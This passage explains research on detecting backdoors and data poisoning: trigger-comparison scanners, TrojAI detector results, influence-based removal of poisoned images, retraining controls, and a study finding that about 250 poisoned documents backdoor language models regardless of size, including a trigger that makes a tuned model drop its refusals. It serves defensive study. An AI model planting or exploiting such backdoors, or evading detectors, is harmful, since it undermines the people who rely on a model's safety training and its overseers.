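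2. Find the corresponding set for images of the first class with and without the suspected patch.
3. Measure how much the two sets overlap. If they share more than a chosen fraction of the smaller set, treat the patch as natural.

The swap has to work in both directions, because a patch can change the answer by hiding the features that identify the first class, without adding any that are typical of the second. A one-way comparison would not reveal this.

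The table shows how the comparison changed the results of two scanners on the second-round models, 276 of which had a planted patch trigger. ABS is another method that reconstructs triggers. (The published table lists 252 infected models for Neural Cleanse, but its accuracy figures fit 276.)

| Scanner | Infected models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 |
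| ABS with the comparison | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 |
| Neural Cleanse alone | 180 of 276 | 332 of 552 |
| Neural Cleanse with the comparison | 127 of 276 | 73 of 552 |

The comparison removed most of the false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared between a fifth and a third of the infected models that the scanners had caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. A third of the models in this test were infected. If only one in a hundred were, ABS alone would flag about 400 of every 1,000 models, and 9 of those would be infected. With the comparison, it would flag about 41, of which 7 would be infected, so about five out of six alarms would still be false.

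Some of the errors are hard to avoid. In one infected model, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed in whether the sign had a red border, so the comparison misclassified the trigger as natural. An attacker can also cause this error deliberately. The EX-RAY team trained an infected model so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same activations as the target class. In the strongest version that still classified images reasonably well, the method could catch the infected model only by also flagging 13 of 20 clean models.

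The team also tried to train the triggers out of five clean and five infected models. The average size of the smallest patch that still worked grew from 19 to 97 in the infected models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. Planted shortcuts may therefore be easier to remove than natural ones, although ten models are too few for a reliable test.

### What TrojAI found about clean models

Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these were between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The second round was an exception, with only 2 of 72, so the teams had largely overcome the problem with similar signs in their best detectors.

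The misjudged models had generally received stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. In the fifth round, half of them were trained on the same one of eleven datasets, a set of grocery reviews. The programme didn't establish whether those reviews taught the models more shortcuts or the detectors simply worked poorly on models trained on them.

A separate experiment tested whether natural triggers are as strong as planted ones. The testers searched for patches that would make clean and infected traffic-sign models fail. On infected models, some of the most successful patches reproduced the planted trigger. No other small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Patches of that size showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign hardly ever worked, so merely covering part of the sign doesn't explain the failures.

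A trigger that works nearly every time is therefore better evidence of tampering than one that works half the time. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable trigger. Testers ran the programme's language-model detectors on 12 models whose planted triggers worked less consistently. Four detectors had perfectly separated infected models from clean ones in earlier tests, but they did worse on these 12, and the worst result was close to guessing. On an earlier set of question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference to detection.

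### Why every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these errors reflect a basic limit, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. The pictures were still plausible and the labels still correct, but adding a hat to other images made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". A detector would need some further assumption to distinguish the hats from predictive features that occur naturally in the data, such as tennis balls.

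Existing detectors get around this by assuming something about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Some assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, and attackers have found ways to prevent this clustering.

Khaddaj and colleagues make a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by how much one more example helps. Let g(k) be the model's average score on images with the feature, after training on a dataset containing exactly k other images with it. The score measures how strongly the model favours the label given in the dataset. Then

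strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The trigger shouldn't work if training includes none of the poisoned examples, and it should work well if training includes all of them, so somewhere in between, each added example must have a large effect. A natural feature with an even larger effect would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have as much reason to worry about it.

This assumption lets the team trace the backdoor to particular training examples. They trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random part of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, and estimated how much each training image affected the model's output on every other image. Poisoned images strongly support one another, so the team searched for groups with the most mutual support. They then deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups (20% in one case) and trained a new network on the rest.

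They tried this on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the training images. Before the deletion, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. Afterwards, the networks got 83% to 85% of them right, and accuracy on clean images fell by only two or three points. A rival method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean images, did slightly better on six of the attacks. But it reached only 71% on an attack that left every label correct, so that training on the poisoned images could still help the network classify clean ones.

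The strongest-feature assumption also failed once. In an attack that poisoned 5% of the images, half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data fixed this. The team could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't know and would have to try several training-set sizes.

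The method also finds the strongest feature whether or not anyone planted it, so it would pick out some group of images for deletion even in an untouched dataset. Someone then has to find out where those images came from.

### Training with and without the suspect data

Once a tester has a suspect group of training examples, a clean-reference control can show whether those examples caused the failure. The tester trains several copies of the model on all the data and several more without the suspect examples, keeping everything else the same, and tests every copy with the trigger. Shrinking the dataset can also change a model, so the tester should train a third group of copies with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead.

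| Copies trained on all the data | Copies trained without the suspect data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Work | The suspect data caused the failure |
| Fail | Fail | The cause is other data, or the design or training method |
| Work | Work | The fault is peculiar to the original model, through altered parameters or an unlucky training run |

Even the first result doesn't prove an attack, because deleting the kennel's photographs would also fix the cat and dog classifier. The control identifies the cause of the fault, but only evidence about where the data came from can show whether someone planted it deliberately.

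Tampering is an unlikely explanation for KataGo's weakness, and we can tell this without retraining it. Other Go programs have the same weakness, so an attacker would have had to interfere with each of them separately.

For large language models, this control requires a lot of computation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind up to that time. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that ratio. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce nonsense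 after a certain phrase. The team trained every combination three times with different seeds.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it didn't work. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

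The team measured success by comparing each model's text with and without the trigger. This shows that the model writes normally without the trigger, but doesn't by itself show that the poisoned documents caused the nonsense. Tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp" can also make a model produce nonsense, and nobody planted them. All 72 models had some poisoned data, so none was a fully clean reference. But the models with 100 poisoned documents are nearly as good a reference, because a trigger that was confusing in itself should have confused them too.

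A further test, on a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, used a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused a switch, so the model had learned to respond to the trigger in particular and hadn't just become unstable around odd text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed. This time they trained a matched model without the poison. It scored about the same as the poisoned model on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

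The 250 poisoned documents would be hard to find by reading samples of the training data. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models were trained on about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 15% chance of including any of the 250. Further training on only clean text isn't a dependable defence either. In the language-switching models, it weakened the backdoors slowly, at rates that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release.
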